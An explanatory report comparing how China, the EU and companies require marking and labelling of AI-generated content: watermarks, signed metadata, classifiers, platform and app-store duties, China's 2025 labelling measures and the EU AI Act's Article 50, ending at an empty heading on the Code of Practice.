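# Central, federated and voluntary control of AI content rules, and what each means for oversight

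## What AI content rules require and where they can be applied

AI content rules are laws, standards and company policies for text, images, sound and video made or altered with artificial intelligence. Most require someone to mark such content so that people or machines can recognise it. Some also limit its spread or ban it, as many do with fake sexual images of real people. Much of the worry is about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. The EU, China and California have all made some form of marking a legal duty, as Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues note in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), and most of the largest social media platforms have their own labelling measures.

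### One video, from the AI service to the viewer

Suppose someone installs a video app on a phone, types a description of a politician taking a bribe, gets ten seconds of convincing footage and posts it.

The company behind the app's AI system is the provider. A rule can require the provider to refuse the request, so that the video is never made and nobody has to find or label it. If the provider does make the video, a rule can require a notice on the picture, machine-readable marks in the file, or both. A rule can also require record-keeping. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a provider may supply a copy without a visible notice if the user asks for one, but must then keep logs for at least six months. California's law requires providers to offer the public a tool for checking whether content came from their systems,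 according to the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

An app store can't label the video, because the video never passes through it, but it can decide which tools reach people's phones. A rule can require the store to ask developers whether their apps generate content and to check how they label it. Apple and Google already have policies against "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In January 2026 Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads in total. After the investigators shared their list, Google removed 31 and Apple 25, Android Authority reported. A store can therefore remove dozens of tools at once, but it has to look for them. Apple and Google apparently hadn't looked thoroughly, since the same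 investigators again found apps of this kind on offer in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

A rule can also require the person who posts the video to declare it as AI-made, and platforms rely heavily on this. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reported in December that Instagram was putting more of the burden on creators. Honest users will mostly comply if they know what counts, but someone forging a bribery video has no reason to declare it. Knowing what counts can also be hard. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 14 platforms with disclosure rules but no common threshold. DeviantArt, an art site, exempts an image with only a small, insignificant AI component, while the publishing site Medium requires disclosure of any AI text or image, apart from help such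 as grammar checking.

Rules can require the widest range of actions from platforms. A rule can require a platform to search each upload for marks, ask the uploader, run its own detection software, show a label beside the video, slow the video's spread or take it down. A missing label can itself be a reason for restriction. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook moved to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content in the same week as the Instagram change. A rule can also require platforms to leave existing marks intact, because platforms often destroy them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-made test files and downloaded them again, most of the original marks had gone, although those used by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools tended to survive.

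Rules require little of viewers and sometimes benefit them. According to Young and colleagues, California will require large platforms, from January 2027, to let users inspect the information the platform has found about a file's origin.

### How the marks work, and how they fail

Policy documents often call all of these techniques "watermarking". In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 49 American and EU documents, most of them bills, and found that the word could mean anything from one specific technique to every method of tracing content. This ambiguity is a problem because the techniques prove quite different things.

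A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption, a logo in the corner or a spoken announcement. It needs no special software and helps to make disclosure a norm. It is weak evidence, however, because it proves only that somebody put it there, and a novice can crop it out or paste a copy onto a genuine recording.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. Cameras have long recorded the date and place of a photograph this way, and anyone can edit such entries. Signed metadata, for which C2PA is the main industry standard, is much harder to fake. The tool that makes the video records how the file was made and computes a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes. It then signs the record with a secret key. Checking software later confirms that the signature belongs to a trusted signer and recomputes the hash. If everything matches,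 nobody has altered the file since it was signed. The record may still be false, because someone who controls the device can make it sign a false one. A more common problem is that metadata disappears when a person takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file, and checking software can't tell where a file without metadata came from.

A watermark avoids that problem because it sits in the content itself, as an imperceptible pattern in the pixels, the sound wave or the wording. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among several plausible candidates. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes a well-known scheme in which each token seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens for the next choice, but too slightly for readers to notice. A detector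 that has the splitting rule counts the green tokens and computes how likely that count would be by chance.

If the lists are equal in size, a person who knows nothing about them will use about 100 green tokens in every 200, give or take seven. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a message of 20 tokens, the same proportion, 14 or more green, occurs by chance about one time in 17, so short texts are hard to judge. Computer code is also hard to judge. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts weaker watermarks in code than in stories, because code has fewer interchangeable ways to write the next token. Since the result is always a probability, somebody has to pick a cut-off, and a stricter one accuses fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

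Watermarks also depend on cooperation, because a detector has to match the watermarking scheme. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) describes the schemes of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as incompatible. Publishing a detector lets everyone check content, but it also lets forgers test their work against it. Skilled attackers can remove even the best current watermarks, or add them to content that shouldn't have them.

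A classifier is a program that estimates from content alone whether AI made it. It needs no help from the provider, so it is the fallback for unmarked content. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own classifiers might reach about 95% accuracy on output from known AI systems when nobody is trying to fool them. If 100,000 of a million uploaded videos were AI-made and the classifier erred 5% of the time in each direction, it would miss 5,000 AI videos and wrongly flag 45,000 real ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. The Microsoft study calls it a paradox that greater accuracy makes a classifier's remaining mistakes more damaging, because people trust it more.

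Combining techniques helps because a watermark can carry a reference number that leads back to a stored copy of lost metadata. The EU's voluntary code on marking calls for several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (stored summaries of known files, used for matching). Only 20 justified high confidence about a file's origin, and all of them depended on a valid signed record, either attached to the file or recovered through a watermark.

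Even an accurate AI mark can mislead. A genuine photograph of a riot may correctly carry one because someone retouched it with an AI tool, but if a platform reduces the mark to "made with AI", viewers may dismiss a real event. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* objects on similar grounds to turning hidden watermarks into blunt public labels on work that a person and an AI made together. Showing which part of the picture changed would partly address this problem, but it would not settle how much AI involvement should trigger a label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts such threshold questions among the hardest in EU law on the subject.

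### Chokepoints

Rule-makers who want to reach most AI content need a chokepoint, a point that much content must pass through and where a single rule can apply to all of it, because they can't pursue every person who posts a video. The obvious candidates are AI services, app stores and social platforms.

The idea is older than generative AI. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides the path of data across the internet into five phases: the source, the source's internet service provider (ISP), the "cloud" of networks in the middle, the recipient's ISP and the recipient. Zittrain argued that the phase at which a government intervenes strongly affects how well the intervention works and what harm it does. Sources are numerous, often anonymous and often abroad, while ISPs near the recipient are local and have assets that a court can reach. These ISPs were also few, with ten companies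 taking about two thirds of American ISP revenue in 2000.

Pennsylvania tried this with a 2002 law that gave ISPs five business days to block child pornography after the attorney general notified them, on pain of criminal penalties. The law showed how much a government can do through a handful of companies, but it also had drawbacks. The ISP WorldCom insisted it couldn't separate Pennsylvanians from its other customers, so it blocked the sites for everyone. Another order concerned a page on a Spanish host, and blocking it would also have cut off the host's unrelated users, but the host took the page down first. A judge could approve an order without hearing from the site's owner, and people who tried to visit a blocked site got no explanation.

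Zittrain's ISPs could do little more than pass data along or drop it. An AI service or a platform can also label a video and let it through, which is far milder than blocking it. Control is similarly concentrated, though, and there is a similar temptation to extend it. Once a company has built a system for sorting content at a chokepoint, whoever controls that system can use it for other kinds of content.

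### Who decides, and where the rule applies

Debates about AI content often merge two questions: who decides the rule and at which chokepoint it applies. "Platform regulation", for example, can mean rules written by a government or by the platform itself. The examples below show that the answers to the two questions vary independently. The EU entries follow Rijsbosch and colleagues, and the Google entry comes from *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on the company's image watermark that predates the EU's marking duty.

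| Who decides | At the AI service | At the platform |
|---|---|---|
| One national government (China) | Providers must write marks into the file's metadata | Platforms must check for those marks and show a label |
| Common law with several enforcers (EU) | Providers must add machine-readable marks | The largest platforms must reduce systemic risks, and labels are one listed way to do it |
| Companies themselves | Google watermarks all the images its AI makes | Facebook limits the reach of unlabelled AI content |

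App stores fit the same pattern. Chinese law requires them to check an app's labelling materials, while Apple and Google wrote their bans on nudify apps themselves.

The rows correspond to three types of control. Under central control, one national authority writes the rules, directs their enforcement and can give orders at every chokepoint. Under federated control, several authorities, each with its own powers, divide the enforcement of common legal rules. Under voluntary control, companies set and apply the rules themselves, alone or through shared standards, with no legal duty to do so.

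No real system is purely central, federated or voluntary. China comes closest to central control, through its national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). But its labelling measures also give telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities a part in handling violations, and they only encourage watermarks. The EU supplements its binding duties with a voluntary code, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. Facebook's new rule is also hard to classify, because the company wrote it in a year when EU law already expected very large platforms to address deepfakes.

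### Three tests and two kinds of oversight

Three tests show what these differences mean in practice. Speed is the time between someone identifying a problem and a safeguard working at the chokepoints that matter, and the date a law passes can be a poor guide to it. Enforcement covers whether anyone notices violations and can make the violator stop or pay, and how much of the content that should be labelled actually is. Misuse covers how easily those who hold the power could turn it against critics, competitors or lawful speech, and who could stop them. Doing well on one test can mean doing worse on another. For example, Pennsylvania's blocking orders were quick partly because nobody had to hear the other side.

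"Oversight" has two meanings here, and writers should say which one they intend. It can mean the ability to find, label, restrict or remove AI-generated content. It can also mean the ability of courts, researchers, journalists or the public to see and challenge what a regulator or company does to control that content. A platform might provide the first kind without the second if it labels every AI video correctly but doesn't let outsiders learn which videos it has made harder to find.

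## China: one national regulator and duties on every company in the chain

China imposes duties on every company that handles AI content between the model and the viewer, and the CAC coordinates enforcement. The regulator built the system gradually. In 2019 it had a brief instruction to label fake video and audio, and by September 2025 it had a binding specification that set the height of the letters on a label.

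### Four sets of rules, 2019 to 2025

The first rules to cover deepfakes were the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), a set of provisions on online audio and video services. The CAC issued them with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 1 January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Article 11 required services and their users to conspicuously label "non-authentic" audio and video made with techniques such as deep learning, but it didn't define "conspicuously". Article 12 gave platforms a stricter duty. They had to deploy technology to identify such material, and if they found any without a label, they had to stop transmitting it at once and could resume only after labelling it.

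The next set of rules dealt mainly with the algorithms that choose what people see in a feed. The final text of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) dates from 2021 and took effect in March 2022. Article 9 extended the rule about labelling before further transmission, which had covered audio and video, to any algorithmically generated information, including text. The provisions also created a national filing system for algorithms, which later AI rules reused.

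The third set of rules, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), moved the main duty from the platform to the AI service. "Deep synthesis" was the regulators' term for roughly what people now call generative AI. The provisions have been in force since 10 January 2023. In AGORA's English text, Article 16 requires providers to attach unobtrusive marks to whatever their users make, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public. Today's embedded marks and visible labels developed from these requirements. The provisions also forbid anyone to remove the marks by technical means, and they extend the rules to app stores and to "technical supporters", which supply models to other firms' services. Separate measures on generative AI followed in 2023 and largely repeated the filing duties.

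Companies still didn't know exactly what a compliant label looked like. The Chinese central government's 2025 labelling measures listed where a label goes in each medium and what information an embedded mark contains. They also set out how platforms should sort uploads according to the evidence that AI made them. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, added the measurements and the data format, and both documents took effect on 1 September 2025. Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" are binding, while those with "GB/T" are only recommendations. According to *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology rules, binding standards have nearly the authority of law and are often more useful than the law itself to the staff who have to comply.

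The newest rules add to the older ones rather than replacing them. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an analysis by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, treats the 2025 measures as implementing rules for the 2022 provisions, and notes that the 2019 provisions still apply to audio and video that the later measures don't fully cover. This overlap makes it unclear whether platforms must actively look for unmarked AI videos.

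### Filing

The filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could influence what people think or help them to organise. On paper, it is a light duty to register after launch. Under Article 24 of the 2021 provisions, a company files within 10 working days of starting the service, giving details such as the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. The national or provincial cyberspace office then has 30 working days to accept a complete file and issue a number, which the company must display. The first public list of deep-synthesis services, in June 2023, had 41 entries, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023).

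For public chatbots and image generators, regulation is much stricter in practice than the written rules. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process in 2024. They said the original algorithm filing was mostly a formality. The second filing, for generative AI, required the company to give the provincial office test accounts before launch. The company could then go through several rounds of testing and retraining until the CAC was satisfied with the model's answers. No company formally fails, but one that can't satisfy the regulator may never launch.

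Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang described firms as merely registering their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan saw something closer to a licence, because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public-facing generative AI, but they date from 2024, and the lawyers interviewed said the procedure kept changing.

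Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement, in which the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial counterpart. A product that directly uses a model someone else has already filed will probably need only a registration, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 435 applications or functions had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

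Article 12 of the 2025 measures requires providers to hand over material about their labels during filing and security assessments. The regulator can therefore see how a company plans to label its output, and can object, while the product is still in testing. But the labels may work less well than planned once millions of people start to copy and edit the output.

### Visible labels and their sizes

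A provider must add a visible label where its service might confuse or mislead the public. This condition is broad, because Article 17 of the 2022 provisions lists chatbots, synthetic voices, face-swapping and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. The national standard's list of typical cases includes ordinary text-to-image, music and text-to-video tools. OCPL points out that the rules don't clearly define what counts as confusing, so a cautious company has good reason to label nearly everything. A service outside the Article 17 list must still give users a way to add a label.

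The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets the wording and size of written labels. A label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", together with a word for "generated" or "synthesized". On an image, it must appear at an edge or in a corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A video must show a label of the same relative size on its opening frames for at least two seconds at normal speed. For an upright phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the characters must be at least 54 pixels tall.

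A two-second label lasts for a fifth of a ten-second clip but only about 0.3% of a ten-minute one, and someone who joins the longer video late will miss the label. The measures partly make up for this. Article 4 also calls for a notice around the area where the video plays, according to the Chinese text shown beside a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. If the provider lets people download the video, the file must contain the visible label too.

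For text and sound, the standard allows much smaller notices. A text can carry a small raised "AI", similar to a trademark sign. A recording can open with a spoken notice at normal speed, or with the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The CAC justifies these short forms by saying that a longer notice would interrupt reading or listening more than a caption interrupts looking at a picture. The rhythm is brief, but only listeners who have learnt what it means will understand it.

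### The embedded mark

Article 5 of the measures requires providers to write the embedded mark into the metadata of every AI-made file they supply, even if the content couldn't confuse anyone. A chatbot's reply on a screen isn't a file and has no metadata, so "all output" here means all files. The measures only encourage watermarks and hidden marks in the wording of text. An official told reporters that this was because both were still technically difficult or likely to raise companies' costs, according to a Q&A that Geopolitechs also translated.

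The mark is a short piece of structured text under the heading "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It has seven fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-made content, 2 for possibly AI-made, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service |
| ProduceID | The AI service's unique number for this item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the AI service, such as a digital signature |
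| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

When the AI service first writes the mark, no platform has handled the file yet, so the service enters its own details in the platform fields too. Each platform that later publishes the file replaces the details in those fields with its own. The standard allows only one mark per file, so after a video has passed through three platforms, its mark lists only the AI service and the third platform. The CAC chose this to save companies the cost of storing and transmitting a growing list of platforms.

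The compulsory part of the mark is ordinary text that anyone with a metadata editor can change. Signed metadata such as C2PA's would expose such a change. A Chinese provider may add similar protection in the first reserved field, but the standard does not require it. Article 10 of the measures instead prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so.

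### App stores, users and the Article 9 exception

The 2022 provisions already required app stores to check whether a deep-synthesis service had filed and completed its security assessment, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that broke the rules. Under the 2025 measures, when a developer submits an app, the store must also ask whether it generates content with AI and, if it does, check the developer's material on labelling. This is mostly a check of documents, and Article 7 does not require the store to test whether the app labels its output.

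Anyone who posts AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, which the platform must provide and remind people to use. The poster's duty is separate from the provider's, so someone who downloads a properly labelled video and uploads it again still has to declare it.

Article 9 lets users ask for output without the visible label. OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but doesn't want a large notice across the picture. The provider may agree if its user agreement spells out the user's labelling duties and responsibilities. It must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the embedded mark stays in the file.

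The exception postpones the visible label and makes the user responsible for adding it. According to the CAC official, a user who later publishes the clean copy must first declare it and add a visible label. But the provider is allowed to delete its log after six months, and the user can post the file after that. If the metadata is also gone, there may be nothing to connect the file with the service that made it. Providers also use the exception commercially. OCPL reports that ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina offers output without the visible label as a paid feature. The measures do not address price.

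### One video, uploaded four ways

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes an AI-generated video that Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted in August 2025. The short video celebrated a new Maybach, and old friends called him to ask for loans. Wang owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. China's measures requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

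If Wang had made the video after that date with a Chinese AI service that followed the rules, the service would have put a caption on the opening frames and embedded a mark with the value 1 in the file. What viewers saw would depend on whether the file was altered before Wang uploaded it and whether Wang declared it as AI-generated.

| What Wang uploads | What the platform finds | Notice beside the video | Value in the mark |
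|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | The embedded mark | This is AI-generated | 1 |
| A screen recording, with a declaration | No mark, but Wang's statement | This may be AI-generated | 2 |
| A screen recording, with no declaration | The caption, or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated | 3 |
| A cropped recording, with no declaration | Nothing | None | No mark |

In the first three cases the platform must also write its name and its number for the video into the metadata. A screen recording uploaded without a mark can therefore have one when it leaves the platform. The next platform can read that mark, although a value of 2 or 3 means the evidence was weaker than an original mark.

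In the second row, the notice says only that AI "may" have made the video, even though Wang has admitted that it did. Under the rule, the wording depends on the platform's evidence, and a platform can't verify a statement about a file with no mark. Viewers who don't know this could reasonably take "may" as a sign that the video's origin is in dispute.

The third category carries the greatest risk for people who have done nothing wrong, because a painter whose style resembles AI output can get the same "suspected" notice as someone hiding a deepfake. The law article *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* lists the lack of rules on remedies among the measures' defects. Older provisions require services to maintain complaint channels, which the painter can use, but the 2025 measures don't specify what evidence is enough to remove the notice or how soon the platform must decide.

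As the fourth row indicates, it is unclear whether platforms must look for unmarked AI content. The legal blog Inside Privacy reads the 2025 rules as requiring platforms to set up detection mechanisms, and OCPL takes a similar view, but the CAC's technology bureau says that detection isn't mandatory. The wording of Article 6 supports the CAC, because it says platforms "shall" check the metadata but requires a "suspected" notice only once a platform has detected something. For audio and video, however, Article 12 of the 2019 provisions plainly orders platforms to deploy identification technology, so a lawyer advising a video platform would probably tell it to run a classifier. No binding rule specifies how well that classifier has to work.

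### The case for one rulebook

The fullest official defence of the system is a signed article published on 2 February 2026 by Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates it in full. Yu argues that viewers and regulators need to know whether AI made a piece of content, who made it, and where it was made. No single company can tell them all of this, because the AI provider knows a file's origin but can't follow it after download, and the platform that receives the file had no part in making it. Yu therefore thinks the state has to assign each company its part and make the parts fit together.

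Yu describes the result as "1+1+N", meaning one document that sets the duties, one mandatory standard that sets the method, and a growing number of practical guides. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* notes that the first guide, on the codes that identify providers inside the embedded mark, came out with the other two documents. Every provider writes the same fields under the same heading, so a platform needs only one program to read all their marks. No one can order the big American AI companies to reconcile their incompatible watermarks in the same way.

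Issuing the standard together with the measures also dealt with an old complaint, that Chinese rules told companies to label content "conspicuously" without saying what would satisfy an inspector. From March 2025 companies had the duty, the measurements and about six months to prepare. Yu adds that large platforms tested the scheme before it became final, and that the CAC chose metadata over compulsory watermarks because many small and medium-sized sites couldn't have managed watermarks. Yu argues that a central authority can find out what the weakest companies are able to do and set a common minimum that they can meet. This is a better argument for central control than the common claim that it works because the state can demand anything.

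Yu also stresses that someone has a defined responsibility at every stage. The AI service labels content at the source, the app store verifies that the labelling function exists, the platform checks and updates the mark, and the user declares AI-generated content. If the user doesn't declare it, the platform may still find the metadata, and if the metadata is gone, the visible caption may remain.

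These layers depend on one another more than Yu suggests. A cropped screen recording loses both the metadata and the caption, which leaves the platform with only its own detection. Even with a duty at every stage, an unlabelled video may be no one's fault. Article 10 bans malicious deletion, but metadata often disappears by accident, for instance when someone sends a screenshot to a friend who later posts it. The friend may not know that AI made the picture, and the provider did everything the law required.

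As evidence of success, Yu reports that major AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months. This shows that the biggest companies complied on a very large scale, but it doesn't measure what share of AI content reaches viewers with a label.

The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, observed that Chinese regulators were building expertise by issuing a series of targeted rules, and that tools such as the algorithm registry made each new regulation easier to create. The labelling measures fit that description well because they use the filing system from 2021 and the two kinds of mark from 2022. The CAC therefore didn't have to invent a system and persuade companies to accept it in the same year.

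Yu places labelling within the Communist Party's effort to keep cyberspace "clean and upright", and names social stability and national security among the things it protects. Yu considers the ability to trace content to its source an advantage of central control. Critics worry that this ability can also help officials find speakers they dislike.

### Is it really central?

The CAC shares enforcement of the 2025 measures with the three bodies that issued them jointly with it: the industry ministry (which supervises telecoms), the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Article 13 leaves each to deal with violations within its own field. OCPL finds a rough division of work, in which the CAC concentrates on whether AI services, app stores and platforms meet the technical requirements, and the police concentrate on people who use AI to spread false information. The broadcasting regulator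 has a smaller role, including action against AI alterations of classic films and television. How the CAC and the police refer cases to each other remains unclear, and research from the police ministry itself has noted that their mandates overlap.

The CAC leads the four bodies, although the arrangement resembles federated control in that the police have powers of their own. Article 3 of the 2022 provisions makes the CAC responsible for overall planning and coordination, while the telecoms and police authorities supervise within their own duties. The CAC also had the main role in the technical standard. The standards agency issued it, but the standard's foreword names a Party cyberspace office, which shares departments with the CAC, as the body that proposed and manages it. The Carnegie Endowment's description of the CAC as "the clear bureaucratic leader" in Chinese AI governance still fits.

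The notice that accompanied the measures went to provincial cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting offices, which do much of the daily work. According to OCPL, the provincial cyberspace offices differ in how rigorously they assess generative AI filings. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether these offices tested models themselves or just passed the documents to Beijing, and Bit Wise speculates that both accounts may be true, in different provinces. A company registered in one province may therefore face a less rigorous assessment than a competitor elsewhere under the same national rules.

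The uneven work of local offices doesn't make them independent. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, applications go to the local office and then to the central CAC for final approval. Enforcement can follow the same line of command. When the CAC found labelling failures at three services in April 2026, the national office guided the local one in acting against them, as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports. Brussels can't simply direct how an EU member state's authority uses its legal powers.

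Differences between platforms are a better reason to doubt that control is fully central. OCPL calls the platforms "semi-independent AI governance regimes" because users' experience depends heavily on each company's business. Rednote, a social platform that markets itself on human connection, has published its own AI governance proposal and removes automated accounts more actively than the state requires. A platform that earns money from traffic has less reason to look hard for synthetic videos that attract viewers. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre, told Xinhua that platforms apply different standards and differ in their ability to detect AI, so content labelled on one platform can go undetected on another after a simple change of format.

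The CAC has left platforms room to differ in how they detect unmarked AI content. It fixed the height of a label's characters at 5% of the shortest side, but it has set no binding figure for how much unmarked AI content a platform must catch, or how many human-made works it may wrongly flag. OCPL describes the CAC's guidance on detection as non-binding and vague. China's central rules therefore specify precisely what a label looks like and who must add it, but when a video arrives without a mark or a declaration, the platform largely decides how hard to look. Yu's article lists better identification of AI content among the technical work still to do, along with watermarks and ways for platforms to recognise one another's marks.

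## The European Union: common rules enforced by national and EU authorities

Many authorities enforce the EU's common rules on AI-generated content. The main rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must embed marks in their systems' output. Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must tell the public about deepfakes and some AI-written text. Social platforms have much less to do than in China. A platform that only carries other people's content has no duty under Article 50, though a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers the largest platforms.

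### The provider's mark

Article 50(2) covers sound, images, video and text that an AI system has generated or altered. The provider must mark this output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that adds an excellent watermark but offers no way to detect it hasn't complied. The Commission adopted them on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but enforcers will presumably follow them.

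The duty applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU. It also applies to free, open-source systems, but not to an open-source model that nobody has yet built into a usable system.

The European Commission concludes from data protection law that the mark should show how the content was made and reveal nothing about the person who made it. It advises providers not to process information about a file's creator for marking purposes. Chinese providers, by contrast, must sometimes log who received a file.

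The guidelines exempt computer code, single words, image captions and messages that pass only between machines from marking. Article 50 itself exempts "standard editing" and changes that don't substantially alter what the user put in. Minor changes include correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye, blurring a face and colouring a black-and-white photograph, but not summarising an article, swapping a face or inserting a person so that the picture's meaning changes. A writing assistant may therefore have to mark a reply that rewrites the user's argument but not one that only corrects the commas.

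The marking technology must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". In the European Commission's interpretation, a reliable method correctly separates AI content from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after someone compresses the file or attacks the mark. Interoperable methods work across different companies' systems. Effectiveness is a method's general ability to make the marks detectable and let people tell which content is artificial.

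The words "technically feasible" limit all four requirements. A provider needn't use a technique that exists only in research papers, but it must keep up as accepted practice improves. Feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, so a start-up can't use its lack of a watermarking expert as an excuse. It may still argue that a technique costs too much for the little it would add. The guidelines accept this in a few narrow cases. For example, metadata alone may be enough for a car's navigation system if its output can't leave the car.

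### The deployer's label

The embedded mark is for software. If the content is a deepfake, the deployer must also add a visible label. The European Commission breaks the legal definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which the content must meet:

1. It closely resembles its subject.
2. The subject exists, or plausibly could exist.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing.
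4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone.

An AI-generated video of a speech by a man who looks like a certain politician meets all four conditions. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails the second. A video of a television presenter walking in front of an AI animation of shrinking glaciers isn't a deepfake either. The Commission doesn't say which condition it fails, but presumably it is the fourth, since viewers can tell that the animation is an illustration.

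The second condition is open to challenge. The Act refers to "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, and the Commission interprets the word to include things that merely could exist. Its reading covers a realistic interview with an invented eyewitness, which can mislead people as badly as a fake interview with a real one. But "existing" doesn't ordinarily mean that, and a company facing a penalty over an invented face could argue this in court.

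Content may meet the fourth condition even if it would fool only children or people with little experience of AI, as long as the deployer can foresee that they will see it. The deployer's intentions don't matter. A company that makes a video for its staff newsletter, however, needn't plan for an employee leaking it online.

People must get the information by the time they first encounter the content. Where viewers are likely to join a video partway through, a notice at the start isn't enough, and the deployer should repeat it later if possible. The disclosure rules are lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. If a film uses AI to make an actor look younger, the deployer must still disclose this, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film.

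The duty to disclose covers text only when a deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. Even then, the deployer needs no label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and, at a minimum, to check the facts. Running a spellchecker or a second AI system over the text doesn't count as review. An article loses the exemption if an AI tool substantially rewrites it after an editor has approved it.

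This exemption will probably cover most of what established newspapers publish, since they already have editors. Websites that post AI articles without reviewing them must still label them. These websites are the most likely to mislead people, and perhaps also the least likely to comply.

The widest exemption is for personal use. In the Commission's example, a private individual who makes deepfakes and posts them on social media has no labelling duty under the AI Act. Anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Other laws, such as those on defamation or data protection, still apply to private individuals.

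### What the largest platforms have to do

Suppose a private individual in Lyon uses an AI service to make a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, then uploads it to a large platform. The service had to put a mark in the file, but the uploader doesn't have to label the video. The platform isn't a deployer, because it had no say in how the uploader used the AI system. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people recognise AI content, but it can't demand this under Article 50. If the platform ignores the mark, viewers will see an unlabelled deepfake even though nobody has broken the AI Act's marking and labelling rules.

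The DSA partly closes this gap. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to mark realistic fakes prominently and give users an easy way to declare them. This covers fakes made with any tool, including skilful manual edits.

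Point (k) is one option on a list, and a platform may choose other measures if they reduce the risk. A platform with many political deepfakes that had neither labelled them nor done anything comparable would have trouble defending its choice, but the Commission would have to base its case on the risk and the platform's whole response, not just on one missing label. In China, by contrast, a platform that finds the metadata must show the notice. In the EU, platforms below the 45 million threshold don't even have this general duty to reduce systemic risks.

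The two laws are supposed to support each other, with the DSA giving platforms a reason to look for the marks that providers add. This works only if platforms read the marks, which neither law expressly requires.

### The Code of Practice

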